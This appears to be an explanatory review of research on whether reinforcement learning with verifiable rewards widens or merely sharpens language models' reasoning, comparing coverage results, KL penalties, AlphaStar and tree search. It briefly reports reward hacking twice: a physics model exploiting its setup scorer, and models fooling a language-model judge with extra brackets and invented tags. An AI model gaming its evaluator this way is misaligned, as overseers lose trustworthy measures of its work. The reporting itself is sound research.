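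In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways, by imitating written solutions and by reinforcement learning with DAPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 256 tries.

| Test set | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
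| Olympiad | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| AMC23 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |

With a single attempt on Minerva, the order reverses, and reinforcement learning scores 40.8% to imitation's 36.0%. Reinforcement learning also widened coverage on the 2024 AIME, where imitation left it unchanged.

Distillation gives a model a target for every token of a solution it might never have written, whereas RLVR gives it one number for a solution it wrote itself. AlphaGo Zero's training was closer to distillation, because its network learned to imitate a stronger player, its own search.

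### Counting the problems gained and lost

Two models can have the same coverage but solve different problems, so Wu and colleagues sorted each question by which of the two models solved it at least once. Their comparisons span mathematics, programming, logic, science and factual questions, and in most comparisons they drew thousands of answers per question.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
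|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only, 256 tries) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

After training, all eight models tested had lost the ability to solve more questions than they had newly learned to solve. The largest net loss was modest, 127 of about 3,400 questions for ProRL-1.5B-v2, and the loss nearly disappeared at 14 billion parameters. Most of the change in performance was on questions that both the base model and the trained model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, for instance, an earlier ProRL model succeeded on 96% of first attempts and the base model on 12%, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

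Some of the losses in mathematics may be problems that the base model had solved only by lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues used up to 8,192 tries on these sets, eight times as many as Yue and colleagues, which makes lucky guesses more likely. The base model's wrong answers are also more varied, so it is more likely to hit the right number by accident. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false successes matter with so many tries.

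Coverage can also rise and then fall within one run. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. On AIME 2025, it solved 70% of the problems at the start, 73% at several points in the first half of training and 67% at the end. On Olympiad problems, coverage fell from 88% to 80%. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used 320 answers per problem on 150 problems that allow several kinds of solution. The share of these kinds that the model found rose from 18% before training to 54% at step 50, then fell to 25% at step 275. Of the problems solved at step 50, 33 were unsolved at step 275, and no problem went from unsolved to solved between those steps. Whether a run seems to have widened or narrowed the model's range can therefore depend on when it stops.

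### Reach in twenty released models

Distillation had already widened the range of problems that the base models for Yang's twenty released models could solve. Reinforcement learning then expanded that range by a net 2.1 points at most.

Yang measured reach with only eight tries per problem, and so checked whether the apparent new solutions were real. The check covered 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved and its base had finished and got wrong eight times out of eight. For 121 of them, Yang gave the base model 56 more tries:

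- The base model solved 87 of them.
- On another 22, the difference disappeared when Yang generated new answers.
- In nine cases, the two models differed only in the form of the answer.
- Three were real differences in physics.

Reading the other 23, without extra tries, added two more, for a total of 5 real cases out of 144 (3.5%). Problems only the base model solved were slightly more common than problems only the trained model solved.

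Yang also looked for the step that made the trained model's solution work. There were 26 cases where the base model was sometimes right and a single step decided the outcome, and in all 26 that step appeared in the base model's answers. In 17 of them, the base model took the step in its wrong answers but failed to carry it through. This suggests that training makes the model better at completing arguments it can already begin.

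The figure for reach is small partly because Yang counts a problem as out of the base model's reach only if the base finished all eight answers and got none right. This excludes problems the base never solved but ran out of tokens on at least once. Those problems account for about a tenth of the gain for most of the models, and a third for models whose bases often ran out of tokens. Counting them as out of reach would raise net reach to 6.7 points for one model, ProRL v2, and leave all the others below 2.

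### Supplying the missing knowledge

If reinforcement learning can't find new solutions alone, giving the model what it is missing might help. Yang tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved. Yang supplied the setup, which is the choice of principles and quantities that comes before any algebra.

Yang supplied the setup in five ways. A hint in the prompt left the score on 87 held-out problems within 0.03 of the score from plain reinforcement learning. Showing the model a teacher's full derivation lowered the score by 0.05, and a written setup lowered it by 0.03. Fine-tuning the model to begin with questions about the setup left the score at the base model's level. When Yang rewarded a good setup directly, the model learned to exploit the scorer, so this attempt gave no usable result.

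Plain reinforcement learning raised the held-out score from 0.16 to 0.26, mainly by teaching the model to finish in time. Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 0.10 to 0.28 but did not improve it on the other hard problems.

The experiment is small, with one run of at most sixty updates per method, and Yang can't tell whether the knowledge failed to transfer or the methods failed to teach it. ProRL v2 trained about fifty times as long and accounts for two of the five real new solutions, so a much larger experiment could give different results.

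### Larger models and agent tasks

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports the 14-billion-parameter test described earlier, in which coverage fell by one problem. Verma cancelled a planned longer run because of that result. The same training run also lowered the model's score on AIME problems from 45.8% to 22.2%, while a run that adjusted only a small set of added parameters scored 46.7%. The second run was half as long, so the two aren't directly comparable. But some of the lost ability may come from an overly aggressive update rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

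A broader test on models of similar size found that coverage rose in some cases and fell in others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them 1,024 tries per test problem. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered coverage, especially in mathematics. On the planning puzzle BoxNet, however, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%. On programming problems, coverage rose or fell depending on whether the training set included code.

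Cheng and colleagues explain how training can both add to and remove from the problems a language model can solve without teaching it a new strategy. In their theoretical model, an answer begins with a choice of strategy. Training keeps the strategies that earn the most reward on the training problems, drops the rest, and leaves the surviving ones in their original proportions. Suppose the base model picks strategy A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%, and training keeps only B and C. Their shares become 99% and 1%. The trained model can no longer solve a problem that requires A. Its chance of solving a problem that requires C rises from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, which raises pass@128 on that problem from 12% to 72%.

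A language model also labeled the strategies in real answers. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that such a strategy is new, because a strategy the base model uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time.

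Mathematics and code make up much of the pretraining data, so base models might do relatively well there and worse on agent tasks, where a model takes actions over many turns. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and released models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, on three sets of agent tasks. The base models were given a simple harness, consisting of a prompt and a tolerant interface for calling tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in 128 tries, and the released version solved 56%. The released version solved 26% of tasks on every try, while the base model solved none on every try.

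The "sharpening tax" measures how much less a model gains from extra tries after post-training, and it was positive in 36 of 42 cases. A positive tax doesn't necessarily mean that coverage fell, because a model that solved every task the base model could solve, all on the first attempt, would also have one. The released models had also been through other kinds of post-training, so comparing these pairs can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

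Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Averaged over five runs, pass@1 (the success rate of a single attempt) rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they raised the sampling temperature during training on problems the model kept failing, pass@128 reached 69.7% and pass@1 reached 61.1%. So part of the drop in pass@128 came from how attempts were sampled during training.

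Reinforcement learning sometimes clearly widens the range of problems a model can solve. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal program specifications solved 96.3% of problems within 256 tries after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. Some experiments with agents also suggest that the range can widen.

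### How few tokens change

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models write answers to mathematics problems and checked which token the trained model would have preferred at each position. Across four pairs of models, the base and trained models disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, where the base model was uncertain about the next token. At these positions, the trained model's choice was usually the base model's second most likely token and almost always among its top five. Verma found that the change was also concentrated in the 14-billion-parameter model, where 5% of the tokens accounted for half of it.

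Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write and swapped in the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This was certain to match the trained model's accuracy exactly, because with no randomness in the sampling, replacing every disagreement reproduces the trained model's own answer. A more informative version, which swapped tokens only where the base model was unsure, matched the trained model in one pair of models and recovered much of the gain in the others.

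They also trained base models without reinforcement learning, using a few hundred of the base model's own answers and adjusting the model only at points where it was uncertain. These models equalled or beat the ones trained with reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gets close to the trained model's accuracy by fixing only the first few words of the base model's answer. Much of the rise in pass@1 therefore seems to come from behavior that the base model can already produce.

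Changing a few tokens can still change what a model can do. If 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution are changed, 20 tokens differ. If the base model would choose each of those 20 one time in five, it would choose them all about once in 10^14 attempts, although other routes to the answer may be easier. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested this on 19 AIME problems that a base model had failed in all 16 of its tries. When some of its tokens were replaced by the trained model's choices, the base model produced 38 correct answers to these problems. Each correct answer contained about 240 replacements that changed the text. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary rewording, and less than 3% were words such as "Wait", which often mark a model reconsidering its work.

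## Does the pull towards the pretrained model explain the difference?

The pull towards the pretrained model explains little of the difference. Many recipes for reinforcement learning on language models add a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play and had no such model to stay close to. The penalty could explain why language models mostly get better at what they could already do, if it holds them near their starting point. But language models also narrow when they train without it, and AlphaStar trained with such a penalty and still improved greatly.

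### How far a fixed anchor lets a policy move

The anchor is the reference policy in the penalty, written π₀ here. The penalty measures the distance from it as

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under π₀. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus the penalty,

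Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the best possible policy in a few steps. It treats the probability of each answer as a separate variable and adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that all the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero, so for every answer

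r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β − λ = 0

Solving this for π(y) gives π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), times a factor that is the same for every answer. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as a Bayesian update, in which the anchor is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

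In RLVR the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula therefore multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same number, exp(1/β), and leaves the weight of wrong answers unchanged. If p is the total probability of a correct answer, the odds p/(1 − p) rise by a factor of exp(1/β).

The optimal policy is a pure case of sharpening, since it keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers. If the base model solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, the optimal policy does too.

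Suppose β is 0.25 and the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The factor is exp(4), or 54.6, which raises the odds from 0.0010 to 0.0547 and the probability to about 0.052. The model is about fifty times as likely to solve the problem, but it still fails 19 times in 20, and further training with the same pull towards the base model would not help.

The result depends heavily on β:

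| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Optimum if p starts at 0.001 | Optimum if p starts at 10^−10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.052 | 0.000000005 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.957 | 0.000002 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10^8 | 0.999998 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 10^434 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

As a rule of thumb, correct answers end up with more than half the probability if they start above exp(−1/β), which is 0.018 for β = 0.25. The coefficient of 0.001 in the last row is the one that Yue and colleagues used in their test of the KL penalty. At that strength the penalty rules out almost nothing. (The comparison is rough, because GRPO rescales rewards before it applies the penalty.)

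The formula also implies that coverage can't fall, because at the optimum p rises on every problem that the base model could solve at all. In the example with β = 0.25, the chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries goes from 23% to more than 99.99%. A strong pull towards a fixed pretrained model could therefore explain why a model stops improving, but not why it can no longer solve some problems that it used to solve.

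### Replacing the anchor as training goes on

If the trained policy becomes the new anchor after the first round of training, the same factor of 54.6 also applies in the second round. The odds rise from 0.0547 to 2.98, a probability of about 0.75, and a third round raises the probability to 0.994. With a fixed anchor, the probability would have stayed at 0.052.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that k rounds with a renewed anchor and a penalty of β have the same optimum as a single round with the original anchor and a penalty of β/k. Three rounds at 0.25 are therefore equivalent to one at about 0.083. Renewing the anchor in effect weakens the penalty, which raises the limit on how probable a rare answer can become but leaves the proportions among correct answers the same.

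Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of anchor when training models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model to score the summaries. They tuned the strength of the fixed and renewed penalties separately. The table gives the share of summaries that a stronger reward model rated above a reference summary.

| Starting model | Fixed anchor | Renewed anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
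| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed penalty, however weak, matched the renewed anchor, although the two should have the same optimum. So the outcome depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum. On a second task, following general instructions, the renewed anchor did slightly better than the fixed one for one model size and worse for two. These results only measure average quality, so they don't show whether a renewed anchor widens coverage.

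### The anchor inside AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero has an anchor too, in the penalty that its search implicitly applies for departing from the network's own probabilities. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* gives the exact objective, which is to maximize

Σ_a q(a) · y(a) − λ_N · KL(π_θ ‖ y)

Here y is the search's policy, q(a) is its value estimate for move a, and π_θ is the current network, which serves as the anchor. The weight of the penalty is λ_N = c · √N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations, |A| the number of legal moves and c the exploration constant of the search. The exact solution is

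y(a) = λ_N · π_θ(a) / (α − q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the three-move example from the account of AlphaGo Zero, the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values were 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6. After ten simulations, λ_N is 0.24, close to the β in the language-model example, and the formula gives the three moves 21%, 9% and 69%. The actual visit shares were 30%, 10% and 60%. After 1,600 simulations, λ_N has fallen to 0.025 and move C gets 96%. The network then learns to imitate the search result, and the updated network becomes the anchor for the next search. AlphaZero's anchor therefore stays close to the current policy, and its pull weakens during every search.

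The search also puts the two policies in the opposite order in its KL term, using KL(anchor ‖ new) where the usual penalty for language models is KL(new ‖ anchor). The order matters a great deal for rare answers, as this table of two changes to a policy shows.

| Change | KL(new ‖ anchor) | KL(anchor ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut an answer from 1% to one in a million | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Raise an answer from one in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 0.69 |

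The usual penalty is tiny when a policy drops a rare solution and large when it takes up a new one. AlphaZero's search compares the two policies in the opposite order, which makes the penalty much smaller for new moves and larger for dropping old ones. This may be part of why AlphaZero could change its play so much.

### AlphaStar improved greatly with a fixed anchor

AlphaStar is the best test of this explanation among the game systems, because throughout reinforcement learning a KL penalty pulled its policy towards the starting policy, which had been trained on human games.

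*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how DeepMind trained a program to play StarCraft II. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10^26 possibilities. DeepMind trained the starting policy on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. This policy played anonymously on the game's public ladder and averaged a rating of 3,699 across the three playable races, which put it in the top 16% of players.

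Reinforcement learning then rewarded wins with +1 and losses with −1 in games against a league of other agents. After 27 days, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players. After 44 days it was in the top 0.15%, with ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the three races. Under the game publisher's formula for predicting results, the starting policy would win about one game in 60,000 against an opponent with the final average rating. Such formulas are less reliable when the rating gap is this large, but the improvement is clearly far more than sharpening.

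A fixed anchor can leave this much room because the change at each step can be small. To make an outcome of probability p nearly certain, a policy has to move a total KL distance of at least log(1/p) from its anchor. For a one-in-60,000 outcome, this is 11, or about 0.011 per action over a thousand actions, though the real distance was probably larger. For a problem that a language model solves once in 1,000 attempts, it is 6.9, or about 0.007 per token over a 1,000-token answer.

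DeepMind also tested how much each use of human data contributed, by adding them one at a time.

| Human data in training | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategy statistics | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent did worse than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which was rated 418. When the agent started from the imitation policy, reinforcement learning added only 84 points without a penalty for moving away from that policy. The penalty added another 380. So in the game system most like a language model, the pull towards the starting policy helped the agent improve.

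*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II* explains the penalty as an aid to exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will play worse when it first tries air units. It is very unlikely to find the thousands of precise steps needed to use them well by trial and error, so it gives them up. The penalty keeps many human ways of playing in use while the agent improves at them. The strategy statistics serve the same purpose. They describe what a human player built in a recorded game, including the first 20 buildings and units, and in some games the agent earned extra reward for following them.

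These tests used only one map, one match-up between races and a shorter run. They don't show whether the penalty would still have helped after 44 days, or whether it held the final agent back. The anchor was also unusually good for this purpose, because DeepMind trained it to be diverse.

### Keeping the anchor in order to play like people

Sometimes staying close to human play is part of the goal. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that are strong but still play like humans. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, they point out that programs trained by self-play often make moves that people find hard to understand, which is a problem when people and programs have to cooperate.

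The chess experiments used existing networks trained to imitate human players of a given rating, and the Go experiments used a new network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Each network guided a search of 50 simulations per move but was not trained on the results, so the human policy pulling on the search stayed fixed. The exploration constant c sets the strength of that pull. The larger c is, the more closely the search follows the network's choices rather than its own value estimates.

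| Share of human moves predicted | Network alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professional games | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a moderate pull, the search predicted human moves better than the imitation network did, and it was also much stronger. Some of the settings that predicted better won more than 90% of games against the network alone. Stronger players presumably plan further ahead, and a network that imitates one move at a time misses some of that planning. With a weak pull, the search played less like a human.

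Jacob and colleagues found something similar in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. They wrote the KL penalty explicitly into the search, and the resulting policy predicted human moves as well as the imitation network did while playing substantially better. So a policy can become much stronger while being held close to a fixed model of human play. However, these tests measured improvement over the imitation network, and none of the programs had to beat the best humans.

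### Language models narrow with or without the penalty

To avoid constraining learning, Yue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the training run in which coverage fell step by step. The six algorithms they compared also ran without it. The penalty therefore can't have caused the narrowing, or the lack of growth in coverage, in these experiments.

When Yue and colleagues added a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. They don't explain this result, which is surprising because people usually add the penalty to preserve variety. They tested only one coefficient, so the result doesn't show that the penalty generally makes coverage worse.

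*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also found that pass@k declined with the usual KL term and without one. It reports that swapping the order of the two policies in the KL term, as in AlphaZero's search, improved both pass@1 and pass@k. That would fit the penalties in the table above, where the usual order barely discourages a model from dropping a rare solution.

The method from that paper did no better than ordinary GRPO in an independent test. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, tried it on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, pass@8 was 45.1% with the method, 45.4% with ordinary GRPO and 44.2% for the starting model.

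Li and colleagues also looked at why correct solutions disappear even though the formula for the optimum predicts that their proportions stay the same. They built a toy policy with 300 possible answers. Two groups of 20 answers were correct, equally rewarded and equally likely at the start. With infinitely many samples per update, the groups would have stayed equally likely. With 8, 16 or 32 samples, one group got ahead by chance, and the gap tended to grow faster with fewer samples.

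They then ran 900 trials with varied starting proportions and KL penalty coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. In 832 of them, one group of solutions became so rare within 1,000 steps that batches contained fewer than one example of it on average. Even with the penalty, only 2.6% of those groups recovered in the next 200 updates.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe the same process as a feedback loop. A solution that is slightly more common gets sampled more, so it gets more reward and becomes more common still. They measured its effect on tasks that have many valid solutions, where a program can tell which solution a model has found. On Python problems, a model with 3 billion parameters could solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after it.

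They also varied the strength of a KL penalty to the initial policy in a smaller model. A stronger penalty kept more kinds of solution but lowered pass@8. Storing one example of each kind of solution and training on all of them equally gave higher pass@8 for the same variety, averaged over three types of task. The penalty did better on two types where the initial policy already had plenty of variety, which fits AlphaStar, whose anchor was diverse by design. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that the penalty preserves variety and helps generalization when the base model is already capable, but holds back valid steps that the base model rates as unlikely.

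### Why developers use the penalty at all

The penalty mostly protects against faulty rewards. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on school mathematics problems, first with a program checking the answers and then with another language model judging them.

| Accuracy on test problems | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks answers, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% |
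| Program checks answers, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model judges, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judges, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered accuracy or made no clear difference. With a language model as the judge and no penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. Models learned to fool the judge, for example by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the penalty prevented most of this. A program that plays Go doesn't have this problem, because the rules determine who won.

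Ackermann and colleagues note that developers of recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty when training on rewards that a program checks, while the developers of the Kimi models kept it for stability. As the penalty becomes less common in RLVR, it becomes a less likely explanation for what RLVR does.

### The pull that remains without a penalty

Even without a KL term, reinforcement learning on a language model starts from the pretrained weights and changes them in small steps. In the school mathematics runs that Ackermann and colleagues describe, each step multiplied the gradient by a learning rate of a few millionths.

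GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy, but it measures that distance from the policy just before the update, so the reference point moves at every step. If this limit let a token's probability rise by 20% per update, a token that started at 0.001 could pass 0.9 in 38 updates, and even short training runs have several hundred. Small steps slow the policy's change, but they don't keep it near its starting point if the rewards keep pushing in the same direction.

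AlphaGo Master and AlphaStar both showed that starting weights don't set a firm limit on performance either. In AlphaStar's tests, adding a pull towards the starting policy raised the rating. If the pull were the main obstacle, adding it should have lowered the rating.

The starting policy does control which answers are sampled in training, and Yue and colleagues suggest this as a cause. The pretrained model makes reinforcement learning on text possible because it writes sensible answers that sometimes earn a reward. But most answers that differ greatly from what it usually writes are nonsense and earn nothing, so the updates mainly reinforce what it already does. If correct answers to a problem have a total probability of 10^−10, a group of eight attempts will contain one about once in a billion rounds. No choice of β changes that, because the penalty only affects how the model responds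 to answers it has already sampled.

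## Is text too large a space to explore?

The size of the text space alone can't explain why language models mostly sharpen, because StarCraft II is also too large to search blindly, and AlphaStar went far beyond its starting policy there. It matters more which answers are sampled in training and how much the model learns from the rare ones that succeed. AlphaGo Zero's search tried moves that its network rated low, whereas RLVR normally learns only from what the current policy writes.

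### How the spaces compare

| | Choices per step | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | about 250 | about 150 | 10^360 |
| StarCraft II | about 10^26 | 1,000 | 10^26,000 |
| Text | about 100,000 | 8,192 | 10^41,000 |

The last row uses the longest answer that Yue and colleagues allowed in their training runs. The StarCraft figure of 10^26 comes from *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) and is so large because a player controls many units at once. It also depends on what counts as one action, and *AI and Wargaming* (2020) gives 10^8 or more. If 10^26 is right, choosing one StarCraft action involves about as many options as choosing five tokens in a row, and a game of 2,000 actions has more possible sequences than an 8,192-token answer.

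These counts don't measure how much of the space a policy visits. AlphaStar relied on human games to find the useful part of it, and pretraining does the same for text. The base model that Yue and colleagues trained solved about a tenth of its competition problems on the first attempt, in a space of 10^41,000 possible answers.

Models' answers also become less varied when the space to explore is very small. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes a model with about three million parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens that learned to find its way through mazes. It trained on up to a million different mazes, so it had little chance to memorize them. After GRPO, it solved 39.6% of new mazes on the first attempt and only 43.0% within 256 attempts. It gave nearly the same answer to a maze every time, and a huge vocabulary can't have been the cause.

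### The pretrained model as guide and limit

Yue and colleagues argue that the size of the space and pretraining together limit exploration. The space is so large that a language model starting from random weights would almost never earn a reward, so training needs a pretrained model that already gives sensible answers. But pretraining also confines the model to familiar answers, because the policy gradient makes familiar correct answers more likely and unfamiliar ones, which are mostly nonsense, less likely. Yue and colleagues suggest that starting from a distilled model could help for a time, because its initial behavior is better.

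The argument that text is too large to explore is weak because it assumes that a model has to reach a new solution in one jump. A model could get there gradually if easier problems reward the same choices. Take again a solution that needs 20 unusual choices. If the base model makes each one time in five, it makes all 20 about once in 10^14 attempts. If training on easier problems raised each probability to one half, the whole solution would appear about once in a million attempts, and at 0.8 it would appear about once in 87. The argument would also rule out AlphaStar's progress, since most sequences of StarCraft actions that look nothing like human play are useless too.

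### Chaining skills the model already has

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe one way this gradual route could work. They agree that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens when answers are short (under about 8,192 tokens), the training problems are narrow and the reward is only 0 or 1. But they argue it can do more by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. Base models are often better at checking a solution than at producing one. An answer in which the model writes a step, checks it and revises it is more likely to be correct, so training rewards it, and the chains of attempts grow longer.

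Base models occasionally catch their own mistakes and try another approach. Yue and colleagues print a base model's correct answer to an AIME problem about what the residents of a town own. The model first got a negative number of residents and wrote that this was impossible. Its second approach led to a false equation, and its third gave the right answer, 73.

Chaining can turn an almost impossible problem into an easy one. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets each step right one time in five.

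- If it writes the solution straight through, it succeeds about once in ten million attempts.
- If it goes back after one mistake in ten, it succeeds about once in four million.
- If it checks every step perfectly and tries each up to 20 times, it succeeds 89% of the time.

This would be discovery, because no one could sample the base model enough times to get a solution. On a one-step problem, however, the same habit would add no coverage, because trying 20 times within one answer gives the same 99% chance of solving it as sampling the base model 20 times.

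The benefit also depends on how accurate the checks are. If the model accepted one in ten of its wrong steps, its success rate on the ten-step problem would fall from 89% to about 3%. That is still hundreds of thousands of times higher than its success rate when writing straight through.

The argument fits the growth in answer length that developers see during training, but it doesn't show how often chaining leads to new solutions. Yue and colleagues let DeepCoder-14B, a programming model, use up to 32,000 tokens per answer and still found its coverage no wider than its starting model's. This is a limited test of chaining because the starting model was a distilled model that already wrote long chains of reasoning.

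### Tree search on text

AlphaGo Zero's search used a visit bonus and added noise to try moves the network would rarely play, and it could return to the same position to compare alternatives. A program can also compare alternatives in text by keeping the first part of an answer and sampling new continuations. But an unfinished answer is much harder to judge than a Go position, and text has no short list of distinct legal moves.

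The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo's method while developing its R1 reasoning model, but the attempt failed (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek split answers into steps, searched over them with a value model that scored partial answers, trained both the language model and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. An answer could continue in far more ways than a chess game, and limiting the number of continuations left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps. Search improved the answers, but repeating the process did not keep improving the language model.

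Without a value model, a program has to estimate how good a partial answer is by completing it many times. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) did this for a single mathematics problem, and one search tree used up to 20 million tokens, at a cost of about $100. The search also kept abandoning good partial solutions, which the paper attributes to the bonus for rarely visited branches.

Researchers disagree about what now holds tree search back. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, names the amount of computing required and the quality of the reward signal, and notes that with a poor signal, more search can make answers worse. Li and Tao (2026), in *LiTS*, found that the bottleneck was the model's lack of variety, because a search can only compare the next steps that the model proposes, and the model tends to propose the same ones.

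Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, point to a related problem. A standard tree search picks the branch with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · √(log(N + 1) / N(a))

where Q(a) is the branch's average result, N(a) its number of visits, N the number of visits to its parent and c a constant. In Go, every move is a distinct option. In text, two branches can word the same strategy differently, and the search counts them separately. In one example, the search had visited a substitution argument eight times. It then gave a reworded version of that argument the same bonus as a new method, because each had one visit. If every poor strategy had ten wordings, the search would in the long run waste ten times as much effort.

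Their remedy is to estimate how familiar a passage is from the model's internal representation of it. Each time a representation comes up, they pair it with a new list of random +1s and −1s and train a small added network to predict the list. The values are unpredictable, so the network does best by outputting the average of the lists paired with that representation. After n lists, the mean square of that average is about 1/n. Small outputs therefore indicate familiar passages, and seeing one passage also makes similar passages count as more familiar.

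Zhang and colleagues tested this on contest mathematics with two models that could use tools. The table gives average accuracy across five contests. DAPO trains without search.

| Training | How the model answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | directly | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Tree search, standard counts | directly | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| Tree search, learned counts | directly | 24.3% | 54.0% |
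| DAPO | with standard search | 27.5% | 59.7% |
| Tree search, standard counts | with standard search | 27.8% | 62.1% |
| Tree search, learned counts | with learned-count search | 32.8% | 66.5% |

Searching while answering raised scores by 5 to 13 points, though some of that gain may come from voting, because the search scored each finished answer by whether it agreed with the majority. Training with search improved answers given without search by only 1 to 3 points. The model learned far less of the search's strength than the network did in Go, perhaps because these methods use the tree to calculate an advantage for each segment of an answer and then apply a policy gradient as usual, rather than training the model to imitate the search.

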